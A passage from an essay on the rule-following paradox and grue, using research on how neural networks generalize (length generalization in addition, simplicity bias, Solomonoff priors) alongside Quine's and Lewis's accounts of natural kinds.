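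The million examples did not settle which rule was learned because ε, the chance that an example separates the two rules, was zero. Among random strings of 20 brackets, about 16% separate them, because they have equal numbers of both kinds but don't pair up properly. Eighteen random strings of that length would have had a better than 95% chance of including at least one of these.

A group of 18 transformers behaved more like quus, following the intended rule on familiar strings and an unrelated one on unfamiliar strings. The unrelated rule was to accept any string that began with an opening bracket and reject the rest. They can't have used this rule on the training strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the unacceptable ones. All 18 switched in the same way, giving nearly identical answers.

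### Adding longer numbers

Networks that learn addition from examples might also end up with something like quus. Barman and colleagues trained six language models on 50,000 addition problems each and found that accuracy collapsed beyond the lengths used in training. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the results for four of the models, with the number in each name showing roughly how many weights the model has, in millions (M) or billions (B).

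| Model | Longest numbers in training | How the model receives numbers | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Ordinary text | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Separate number encoding | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Ordinary text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Text plus number encoding | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
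| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Text plus number encoding | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Text plus position markers | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Ordinary text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Text plus number encoding | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The two oldest models, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, got 30% and 36% of the sums right within the training range when they received numbers as ordinary text. With the separate encoding, they got nearly all of those sums right, but only about 1% of sums with numbers three or four digits longer.

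The separate encoding replaces each number with a single list of values and gives the model direct access to the number's decimal columns. A special decoder writes the answer, starting from the units. The other encoding adds similar information to the ordinary text, and training also rewards the model for tracking things like columns and carries. Both encodings improved accuracy much more on slightly longer numbers than on the longest ones.

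To see what had changed inside Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to predict the last digit of the sum from its activations. The classifier was right 12.7% of the time after ordinary training, little better than the 10% expected from guessing, and 84.8% of the time after training with the added encoding. The activations now contained much better information about the answer, but the model's accuracy on longer numbers still collapsed.

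Position markers worked best on the longest numbers. They show which column each digit belongs to, but not how to carry. With them, Qwen3-0.6B got about a third of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than any in its training, compared with none with ordinary text.

The researchers tested step-by-step supervision on a different task, judging whether all the numbers so far in a sequence were positive. They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 40 numbers. Some learned only from the correct answers, while others also learned to write down the previous answer, the number they had just read and the new answer. Those that wrote down the steps remained accurate on longer sequences, but their accuracy eventually collapsed too. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, also did better on short and moderately long sequences when the prompt explained the procedure, but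 it still failed on long ones.

### Correct sums from incorrect working

Barman and colleagues also gave several models an explicit procedure for addition. Each model had to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits, and repeat until nothing was left. It also had to record the state of the calculation after every step. They used 100 problems at each length.

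Qwen3-32B got 90% of the five-digit sums right and 39% of the 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to zero over the same range. Of the 90 five-digit sums that Qwen3-32B got right, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps.

For example, when adding 55,900 + 40,560, the model removed the digits correctly but wrote a zero as the result of every step. Its recorded steps implied an answer of 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Over all lengths up to 50 digits, its recorded carries were right about half the time, the same as if it had always written the same carry.

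So a correct sum is poor evidence that a model followed the procedure it was given. But this doesn't show that the model was computing a rival to addition, since two people can use different methods, always agree, and both be adding. The test shows that the model's written steps often did not produce its answer, but it doesn't show what did.

### A rival function or a failure to carry out addition?

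The models may have done much worse on longer numbers because they had learned only regularities tied to the training lengths, as Barman and colleagues believe, or because they had learned the rule but made mistakes applying it.

Long tasks do cause such mistakes, even when the model has been told exactly what to do. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then told them which words' numbers to add to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without error. That is about 69 steps when p is 99%, and 693 when p is 99.9%.

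However, accumulating slips can't explain the collapse of the small models. Llama-3.2-1B got 94.4% of sums right with numbers of up to 15 digits. If its errors had been independent slips in individual columns, it should have got well over 80% right with 16 or 17 digits, but it got 0.1%. Something other than the number of steps must have changed at the edge of the training range.

Longer numbers also change the format of the input. A model that has never seen a 16-digit number has to find the units column at an unfamiliar distance from the start and match it with the units column of the other number. Position markers improved accuracy without helping with carrying, which suggests that finding and matching columns accounts for much of the problem. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires both representing longer numerals and adding them, and that their experiments don't fully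 separate the two abilities.

Another of their experiments separates knowing what to calculate from calculating it. They asked models to write a general formula for each word problem, then apply it to new numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It got 181 of those 191 right with the original numbers, but only 90 when the largest number in the problem had 13 digits. In these failures, the model had the right formula but miscalculated the answer.

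The size of the models doesn't fully explain the failures either. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote a procedure for addition directly into the weights of two small models, the larger with 1.5 billion weights. In all ten official attempts, the resulting model answered every test sum correctly, with numbers of 1 to 30 digits. The agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits, though it was shown accuracy scores for longer ones. Ordinary training on the same practice material produced a model whose accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the written procedure does part of its arithmetic at high numerical precision. But it shows that models of this size can add long numbers, and that training on examples of shorter sums did not produce one that could.

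This supports part of what Barman and colleagues say. The examples fitted addition, but training produced something else that also fitted them. It is less clear that the result was a stable rival like quus. Showing that would take a rule that predicts the wrong answers, as the first-bracket rule does for the 18 transformers. We can't tell whether the errors follow such a rule from scores that count only whether the whole answer is correct.

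### Long addition in stronger models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong answers of stronger models. They gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell substantially as the numbers got longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could write and run short programs. Its remaining errors then came from not using a program or from miscopying the result.

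Most errors were of two kinds. Sometimes a model shifted one number a few places left or right before adding. Other times it carried when the digits in a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when they added up to 10. Together these accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

The carrying mistakes looked largely like independent accidents. If a model errs on each borderline column with probability p, it gets a sum with n borderline columns right with probability $(1-p)^n$, and this formula often came close to the pattern the researchers observed. About one column in five is borderline, so a model with a p of 1% would get about 98% of 10-digit sums and 82% of 100-digit sums right. *LEAD* (2026) likewise reports that errors in long reasoning tasks concentrate on a few hard steps.

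The shifted numbers had a more regular cause. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, with one or two left over if the length isn't a multiple of three. It was more accurate when none were left over. The error is systematic, but it comes from how the model receives numbers and doesn't look like a different idea of what "+" means.

Giving a model room to work before it answers also helps a great deal. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions right with minimal reasoning and 98.4% with maximal reasoning. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on a mixture of number tasks that included addition, with numbers inside and outside the usual range of lengths:

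| Model | Usual lengths | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Extended reasoning almost removed Gemini 3's difficulty with longer numbers, though it used about 21 times as much text per question and slightly reduced accuracy at the usual lengths. If the model had learned a rule that gave different answers for long numbers, extended reasoning would probably not have corrected them. The improvement suggests that much of the difficulty came from errors in execution.

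These scores don't isolate addition, and the detailed study of long sums used models from 2025, so neither shows how well the newest models add. Models do seem to be improving rapidly on related tasks. In May 2025, none of the models in the informal test *LLM Mental Math* (2025) could multiply two nine-digit numbers. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, including the nine-digit one.

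A sceptic can still define a function that matches every answer a model has given, including its mistakes. For GPT-5, the definition would be a long list of sums with their wrong answers. Most people would prefer the description "addition, with occasional slips in borderline columns and shifted digits" because it is much shorter and predicts where many of the next errors will fall, but the recorded answers fit both descriptions.

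## Does a preference for simple functions pick out one concept?

We could describe GPT-5's answers to sums as "addition, with occasional slips" or give a full list of the sums it gets wrong. Both descriptions would fit its answers equally well, but the list would be much longer. Perhaps a learner can likewise choose between rival concepts by preferring the shortest description that fits the examples.

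Program length makes this idea exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$, written $K(f)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $f$ in a chosen programming language. We can then give each function a prior weight proportional to

$$2^{-K(f)}$$

so that every extra bit halves the weight. The weights match the chances of writing a program by accident. If someone tossed a coin to choose each bit, a particular 30-bit program would come up about once in a billion attempts, and a particular 31-bit program half as often.

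Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964 for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. He gave each sequence the combined weight of the programs that print it. A sequence therefore gains weight both from having short programs and from having many, as Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*.

The prior also limits the combined weight of the grue hypotheses, one for each possible date. A program for grue has to include its date, and later dates generally take more bits. Ebtekar and colleagues use a code that takes 1 bit for the number 1, 3 bits for 2 or 3, 5 bits for 4 to 7, and so on. With this code, the weights of all the positive whole numbers add up to 1. If the instruction to switch to blue takes another 10 bits, the infinitely many grue hypotheses together have only 1/1,024 of the weight of "all emeralds are green".

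No program can work out $K(f)$ in every case. To confirm that a program is the shortest, we would need to know what all the shorter ones do, but some of them may run forever, and we can't always tell whether they will. Researchers therefore have to approximate complexity.

### Green and grue in two languages

The definition of $K$ also leaves the programming language open. Neth compares two short Python programs. One prints zeros for ever. The other prints ten zeros and then ones for ever, and is longer because it needs a counter and a test. But Neth points out that a "gruesome" language could have the switch built in, and the second sequence would then have the shorter program. So the Python comparison alone doesn't show that "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue".

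A result called the invariance theorem limits how much the language can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_A(f)-K_B(f)|\le c \quad\text{for every function } f$$

To see why, suppose we write a program in A that runs programs written in B, called an interpreter. Putting it in front of the shortest B program for $f$ gives an A program for $f$, so $K_A(f)$ is at most $K_B(f)$ plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping A and B gives the same kind of bound on $K_B(f)$, and neither interpreter depends on $f$.

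Two toy languages illustrate the constant's effect. Language A has built-in words for green and blue, and language B has them for grue and bleen. In each language, it takes 5 bits to say that a given built-in word applies to every emerald. Each also has a 25-bit instruction that swaps its two built-in words when they are applied to anything not observed before t.

| Language | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" |
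|---|---|---|
| A (green and blue built in) | 5 bits | 30 bits |
| B (grue and bleen built in) | 30 bits | 5 bits |

The swap instruction translates programs from either language into the other, so here $c$ is 25. Someone who uses A starts with odds of $2^{25}$ to 1, or about 34 million to 1, in favour of green, and someone who uses B starts with the same odds in favour of grue. Since green emeralds observed before t don't change the odds between these hypotheses, the two will still disagree after seeing a thousand.

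The invariance theorem allows this reversal. Changing the language can lengthen one program by up to $c$ bits and shorten another by up to $c$ bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the same function is simpler in both languages only if the two functions' complexities differ by more than $2c$. In the toy case, green and grue differ by 25 bits, and $2c$ is 50. Green is simpler in both languages than a patternless list of colours for a thousand emeralds, which takes about a thousand bits in either. Interpreters for real programming languages are much longer than 25 bits, so the theorem allows much larger reversals.

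In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares the language of grue to a programming language that has no multiplication but has a built-in function $F(x,y)=17x-y-x^2+2xy$. A sensible programmer would change languages, or define multiplication in terms of $F$ once and then forget about $F$. In his view, grue and $F$ go "against the grain of the world". He accepts that why they do is a real puzzle, but thinks it is a puzzle about the world that no analysis of language will solve.

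Aaronson does think that complexity theory helps in another way. If two languages differ only in vocabulary, translating between them adds a limited overhead, while the hypotheses themselves can get longer without limit as learning problems become more complicated. He therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", one that matters less and less as problems grow. (He makes an exception for languages that differ in what they can express, where a description may be exponentially longer in one than in the other.)

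This is a good reason not to worry about vocabulary when comparing a compact theory with an enormous table of data. But the miner only wants to know the colour of one kind of stone after one date, and the rival answers differ by only a few bits. Competing labels for neural features are often just as close. For example, "mentions of dogs" and "mentions of dogs, other than guide dogs" differ by one short phrase.

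### Waiting for the languages to agree

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior often reply that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run. A user of B who considers only our two hypotheses will, like Gold's learner, correct herself once she sees a green emerald after t, even though she gave seeing one a probability of only about 1 in 34 million.

A bad language can also worsen a learner's predictions only by a limited amount. Surprise at an event is commonly measured as $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability one gave the event, so an event given a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise. The first green emerald after t carries about 25 bits for the user of B. More generally, Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner who mixes many hypotheses never accumulates more than $\log_2(1/w)$ bits of surprise in total beyond that of someone who used the right hypothesis from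 the start, where $w$ is the weight the learner first gave that hypothesis.

Neth describes a stronger result, that the predictions of any two of Solomonoff's priors almost certainly converge as the data accumulate. They converge because both priors give every finite sequence some weight, and each prior's weight is at least a fixed fraction of the other's. But the result doesn't guarantee convergence by the time a learner has to act, and Neth notes that it gives no reason to predict green after any finite number of emeralds.

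*Law without law* (2017), a paper on the foundations of physics, considers a yes/no test and a copy that reverses its answers after some very large number N of observations. A theorem in the paper implies that if a test has returned yes often enough, it will probably go on returning yes. The theorem covers both versions, yet before N they have given identical answers and imply opposite predictions about what comes afterwards. The paper resolves the conflict by noting that the theorem applies only once there are enough observations, but it does not state that the number made before N is enough.

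A user of language B recovers soon after t, but another language could have a later switch built in. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, a version of Solomonoff's prior can give any pattern of weights to sequences of a fixed finite length. So however long our record of emeralds is, some language makes blue the simplest prediction for the next one.

Neth mainly argues that this long-run reply conflicts with another one. Solomonoff's prior cannot be computed, and its defenders reply that we can use computable approximations to it. But different approximations need not converge. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable prior, there is a computable sequence whose next digit the prior never predicts better than a coin toss would. We can construct the sequence by calculating at each step which digit the prior makes more probable, and then writing the other one. The sequence is computable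 because the prior is.

For example, a learner that gives equal weight to every sequence of a given length always assigns 0 and 1 the same probability of coming next. If we break its ties in favour of 0, its blind spot is the sequence of all zeros. After a million zeros, it still gives another zero a probability of 1/2. Another computable prior puts all its weight on that sequence and gives each zero a probability of 1, so the two learners' predictions never converge on it.

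In Neth's view, defenders of Solomonoff's prior can either keep the convergence but have a method no one can use, or use a computable method with no guarantee that the choice of language will eventually stop mattering. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants one prior that suits all learners.

### The language a network already has

We can make any prior look like a preference for simplicity by choosing a code that gives the favoured hypotheses the shortest descriptions, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out. Someone who thinks "all grue" is 999 times as probable as "all green" could give "all grue" a 1-bit description and "all green" a 10-bit description, and then say that she prefers short descriptions.

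We can use the same connection between probability and length to find out what an existing learner prefers. Before training, engineers usually draw a neural network's weights at random, and each setting of the weights computes some function. So each function $f$ has a probability $P(f)$ of being the one that the random weights compute. We can treat $\log_2(1/P(f))$ as the function's length in the network's own language. The network's design and the distribution of its starting weights determine these lengths. The training algorithm also affects which function the network learns, among those that fit the data.

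A particular network already has a language, although philosophers can argue about which one a learner ought to use. Engineers can test whether the network favours one concept over a rival by drawing many sets of weights and recording which functions they compute, or by training many copies and comparing the results.

The engineer's choice of encoding still matters, because a measured preference for simple functions is a preference for functions that are simple in a particular encoding. Suppose she trains a network on the date and description of each emerald observed before t, all labelled 1, and it learns to output 1 whatever the date. If 1 stands for green and 0 for blue, the network predicts that later emeralds will be green. If 1 stands for grue and 0 for bleen, the training data and outputs are exactly the same, but the network now predicts that later emeralds will be blue. Neth notes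 the same dependence in Solomonoff's prior, whose predictions vary with how we turn a real problem into 0s and 1s.

### Functions of seven inputs

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this preference in a case small enough to examine closely. Their networks took seven yes/no inputs and gave a yes or no answer. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions.

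The researchers drew 100 million random settings of a ten-layer network's weights and recorded the function the network computed with each. To estimate a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a fixed order as a string of 0s and 1s and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on how well a string can be compressed by reusing earlier patterns. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, much as it does under the prior $2^{-K(f)}$.

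The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases until the networks labelled all 64 correctly, and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any 64 labels. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the remaining cases. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target, the function the researchers wanted them to learn, was simple.

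Mingard and colleagues tested whether the preference for simplicity was responsible by weakening it. They used a type of network in which a wider spread of starting weights makes complex functions more common. With the spread eight times as wide, the networks made many more mistakes on simple targets. Networks with either spread did badly on very complex targets.

Even with the weakened preference, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But this wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. About $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$, so their number doubles with each extra bit. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to start with a complex function as with a simple one. If the probability falls more slowly, the network is more likely to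 start with a complex function. For instance, if it fell as $2^{-0.8K}$, functions of complexity 100 would together be about 65,000 times as probable as functions of complexity 20.

Even the network with the strong preference didn't reliably learn the target. The researchers trained it a thousand times on each of several targets, and it learned many different functions. The most common one was typically simpler than the target. Networks with the weakened preference typically learned functions more complex than the target.

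A learner that prefers simple functions can therefore miss a moderately complex concept by choosing a simpler one that fits the same examples. For instance, if the teacher means "red, except small squares" but hasn't labelled a small red square, the pupil with five labelled tiles will probably guess "red" if they prefer short descriptions.

Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions quite well by combining the probabilities measured before training with how well functions of each complexity fitted the data. This suggests that, in these small networks, most of the preference for simple functions existed before training. They found a similar pattern with photographs and handwritten digits, where widening the spread of starting weights again led to more mistakes on new images. They think training itself introduces other preferences in large modern models, which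 may matter a great deal.

To explain the preference, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and others that a wide network with random weights is more likely to compute a given function if a much narrower network can also compute it. Narrow networks aren't the same as short programs, though, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the preference extends to everything a short program can compute.

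Choosing a measure of complexity also means choosing a language. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures, so their finding doesn't depend on this particular one. But if we shuffled the order of the 128 cases before compressing the answers, many functions that had looked simple would look complex, while the network's preferences would not change. The experiment shows that these networks favour functions that are simple by certain natural measures, but not that those measures are the right ones.

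### Small weights and short programs

Training often adds a further preference, for small weights. Many engineers use weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if they help to reduce the loss. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one class of networks this preference is closely related to a preference for short programs.

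The weights in these networks can only be whole-number multiples of some smallest size. The weight norm is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, or of their squares, and here we can measure it in units of that smallest size. Let $N(f)$ be the smallest weight norm of any network that computes $f$. Musat's theorem says that

$$N(f)\sim\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

where the symbol ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

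The proof has two parts. First, we can turn a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights. If there are $n$ of them, it takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to say where each one is, so the program is about $n\log_2 n$ bits long. Second, we can turn a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the pattern of non-zero weights. Each non-zero weight then carries about $\log_2 n$ bits through its position, and a small fixed part of the network reads the stored program and runs it. The number of non-zero weights therefore approximately determines the length of the program, and vice versa. Rearranging the formula gives the theorem.

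The theorem links an ordinary training technique to an abstract measure of simplicity, but it applies only to looped networks, which run the same layers repeatedly and have as much memory as they need. It also concerns the smallest norm that any network could have, so if training stops at a network with a larger norm, the theorem doesn't imply that this network computes a simple function.

The ratio is also too imprecise to distinguish functions whose complexities differ as little as those of green and grue. If two functions have complexities of 1,000,000 and 1,000,025 bits, the formula gives norms of roughly 50,172 and 50,173. A 1% error in the ratio would change either norm by about 500, so we can't use the formula to determine which function has the smaller norm. The error may be much larger than 1% at this size. Musat's method of storing a program in the weights would need about 375,000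 non-zero weights for a million bits, over seven times as many as the formula gives.

The theorem also doesn't favour any language. It holds whether we measure $K$ in a language with green built in or in one with grue built in, because a function's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, and the effect of a constant on the ratio vanishes as complexity grows.

Musat also studied looped networks with random weights, as Mingard and colleagues had done with ordinary networks. As the looped networks became infinitely wide, either the chance of a small norm fell to zero or almost all of the networks gave no output. So a network that computes $f$ with small weights may exist even though random weights would hardly ever produce it.

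### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which uses the same counting argument as the dax tiles example, applies to these networks too. Averaged over all $2^{128}$ possible targets, they do no better on unseen cases than the learner that guessed at random. So if a preference for simple functions beats chance on some targets, it must do worse than chance on others.

The preference can still be useful despite the theorem, because the average covers mostly functions without any pattern. Fewer than $2^{118}$ programs are shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the $2^{128}$ functions can have a complexity below 118. If the functions people want to learn come mostly from this small group, a learner can do very well on them and lose only on functions people rarely want to learn. The theorem doesn't establish whether they do, because that is a fact about the world.

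Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting applies to learning how to learn, so the past success of simple hypotheses does not by itself justify preferring them now. Suppose the pupil has learned how ten of the teacher's words apply to all eight kinds of tile, and each word stood for a simple concept. The eleventh word could still stand for any of 256 concepts, and what the pupil has seen so far fits all of them equally well.

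Evolution can't solve the problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each of which computes some function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day they receive one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. Suppose the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. Every creature still alive returns those three correctly. But if the original population contained all possible functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in nineteen will return a new number correctly on the fourth day, the same fraction as without selection. In real evolution, simple mechanisms may have been more common than complicated ones from the start, but selection would not have produced that preference for simplicity.

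Another common piece of advice is to consider only a small class of functions, because a function from a small class is less likely to fit the examples by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues show why this isn't enough. They use arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18. The function $f_1(x)=x$ fits the observations for 4, 8 and 11, and so does

$$f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

which returns 9 for 0. There are 361 functions of the form $ax+b$, and $f_1$ is the only one that fits. There are also 361 functions of the form $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$, and $f_2$ is the only one of those that fits. Both classes are small, and each leaves a single answer. A learner still has to know which class to start with.

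Ebtekar and colleagues suggest replacing simplicity with accessibility. They call the information a learner already has, such as books, software and past observations, its information vantage point. A hypothesis is accessible if a short program can compute it using that information. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but its title is enough to identify it for a reader who knows where to find a copy. On this approach, we don't have to choose a language without any prior information, because the languages a learner has are part of its vantage point.

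They prove that a version of Solomonoff's method with access to all this information is, in a sense, optimal. Another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. For example, a predictor that uses $f_2$ from the start would do very well if $f_2$ were the right function, but somebody would have had to build in information equivalent to the examples before seeing them. The result assumes unlimited computing time, so it describes an idealized learner.

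This account of simplicity seems more accurate than one that treats simplicity as a property of hypotheses alone. It explains why people who have our books and instruments find "green" the natural hypothesis. But people whose books and software all used "grue" would have a different vantage point, and the theorem would give them the same guarantee that no accessible method will do much better over the whole run of data. A single bad prediction about the first emerald after t adds too little to the total error to violate that guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues say that their method may not predict accurately.

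### What the simpler hypothesis would be about

Kripke thought that even if everyone agreed on a language in which "plus" was simpler than "quus", this would do nothing to answer the sceptic who asks what Jones meant. He argued that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses, but can't help us work out what the hypotheses are.

*The paradox and the solution* (2020), a lecture handout on his book, summarises his comparison with electrons. Physicists can't see electrons, so they use simplicity as a guide to what electrons are like. A being who could observe electrons directly wouldn't need that guide. But if the sceptic is right, even such a being would find no fact about what Jones meant, so there is no fact for simplicity to help us find.

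Green (2021), in *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein*, replies that this assumes too much about what meanings have to be. Psychologists and ordinary people explain behaviour by citing what people believe and mean. If these explanations are purely causal, Green argues, then meanings are like mitochondria or solar flares, and we accept that they exist because they belong to a well-supported theory. The hypotheses that Jones means plus and that she means quus are then two explanations of her behaviour. We understand both well enough to compare them and can prefer the one that needs fewer unexplained assumptions.

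Green also considers whether explaining people's actions involves holding them to standards of correct thought. An interpreter who does this must assume that Jones already means something by many of her other words. Green thinks Kripke's sceptic gives no good reason for forbidding this assumption.

The causal version of Green's reply works best where the two explanations predict different behaviour. If Jones meant quus, we would need a further explanation of why she answers 125. But if the alternative function differs from plus only for numbers too long for her to read, both explanations predict everything she will ever do. Simplicity is then our only reason for preferring plus, and a sceptic will ask why the world should contain the simpler meaning. The reply also has a problem that Green acknowledges. If meanings are only parts of causal explanations, then as far as those explanations go,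 whether an answer is correct depends only on what people do or are likely to do, whereas Kripke wanted to know why Jones ought to say 125.

Martin Kusch, who defends Kripke's argument, had already included simplicity in *Other responses* (2006), a chapter on replies that he thinks fail.

A bolder reply would make simplicity part of what meaning is, so that Jones means the simplest function that fits her dispositions, whether or not anyone uses simplicity as evidence. This would supply the kind of fact Kripke asked for, and it would cover numbers of any length. But we would have to say which language to measure simplicity in. We might choose the language of Jones's own brain, by analogy with a network's measured preferences. That would make the answer definite, at least in principle, but Jones could then never mean a complicated function by a basic word if a simpler one fitted all her dispositions.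 It is also unclear why her brain's preferences should determine what counts as a mistake.

Kripke's objection has less force against an engineer who wants to know which function a network computes. The network produces a definite output for every input, including those she hasn't tried, so simplicity can guide her as it guides a physicist. Simplicity doesn't help in the same way with the feature that responds to both snow and a white beach. "Snow, with occasional misfires" may be shorter than an exact description of everything that activates the feature. That brevity is a reason to use the label, but it doesn't make the response to the beach a mistake.

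## Does the world itself favour some concepts over others?

"Green" is simpler than "grue" only in a suitable language, and a learner has to get that language from somewhere. Scott Aaronson's remark that grue goes against the grain of the world suggests that the world itself could be the source. Perhaps some properties are special because of how things are, and a good language is one with words for them.

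### An evolved sense of similarity

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine took this view in a 1969 essay on natural kinds, which are groupings that reflect how the world is and not just what people find convenient. Gold is a standard example. Pure samples of gold share a melting point, a density and many other properties, so a chemist who has measured one can predict how the next will behave.

Quine pointed out that an animal can't learn from examples unless it already treats some things as more alike than others. If we reward an animal for responding to a red circle, it will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without such a ranking, an animal would be like the pupil who gave all 256 concepts equal weight.

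Our own ranking often leads to correct predictions. Quine's explanation, reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), is that our sense of similarity, so far as it fits the regularities of nature, is presumably a product of natural selection. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, explains how this improves on Goodman's appeal to entrenchment. Noticing green things, unlike noticing grue things, helped our ancestors survive, so people did not come to rely on "green" by accident.

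The main objection is that all of this selection took place before t. An animal that responded to grue things would have eaten the same leaves as one that responded to green things, and left as many offspring. Evolution therefore can't have prepared us for the emeralds that turn up after t. Buckner says Quine's reply gives only defeasible support, and only if we already accept evolutionary biology.

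Traits that help animals survive may also have little to do with physics or chemistry. Quine accepted this, and *Simple Colours* (2009) discusses his remark that "colour is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles." He expected scientists to replace the inborn sense of similarity with better standards as their theories improved. On this view, our inborn sense is only a starting point, and a different one might have worked as well or better.

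### Natural properties

David Lewis, another American philosopher, wanted to rank properties in a way that did not depend on anyone's sense of similarity. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he called some properties more natural than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, people who use "natural" this way hold that green would still be more natural than grue if nobody had ever existed. The perfectly natural properties rank highest. Physicists try to discover these properties, which may include electric charge. Lewis ranked other properties by how long and complex their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

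Lewis wanted such a ranking partly because simplicity means little without it. Any theory, however complicated, can be shortened to "everything is F" if F is defined as a predicate that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing otherwise. To prevent this, Lewis compared theories only when their basic words refer to perfectly natural properties.

Lewis also used the ranking to answer Kripke. What Jones says and does fits more than one interpretation of "+". Lewis proposed that a correct interpretation must fit her behaviour and, as far as possible, assign natural meanings to her words. Adding isn't perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it means doing one thing with small numbers or another with large ones. Jones therefore means plus by default. Philosophers call natural properties "reference magnets" because, on this view, they are easier to refer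 to than their rivals.

Naturalness also favours plus for numbers too long for Jones to read, where her dispositions don't settle which function she means. The sceptic can't reply by reinterpreting an instruction in her head, because plus is favoured on the basis of a difference between the two functions. Lewis allowed that a person could mean quus, but she would have to make a deliberate effort, for example by defining it and then resolving to use it.

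Shamik Dasgupta has questioned why naturalness should matter so much. He imagines a different ranking, "graturalness", and stipulates that it puts grue above green. If Lewis's defenders say that natural properties matter because they make things similar, Dasgupta defines a matching notion of "grimilarity" and asks why similarity matters more. He is challenging the claim that knowledge about natural properties is more valuable for its own sake, but we can ask the same question about meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that perhaps no claim about what is valuable for its own sake could satisfy him. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why Lewis's ranking has authority.

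Naturalness is also an imperfect guide to which predicates are projectible. Being electrically charged is far more natural than being green, but we would need to examine at least as many emeralds to be convinced that all emeralds are charged as to be convinced that all are green. Learners often can't tell how natural a property is. In the nineteenth century, Alexis Damour discovered that "jade" applied to two different minerals, which suggests that being jade is less natural than being turquoise. Before his discovery, nobody had reason to trust generalizations about jade less than those about turquoise.

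Lewis's naturalness ranking is of limited help with the network feature that responds to both snow and a white beach. "Snow" ranks above "snow or white sand" because the second is a disjunction. But "white ground" contains no disjunction, and it isn't obviously a less natural category than snow. If the two are about equally natural, Lewis's account doesn't settle whether the response to the beach is a mistake.

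### Convex regions of a colour space

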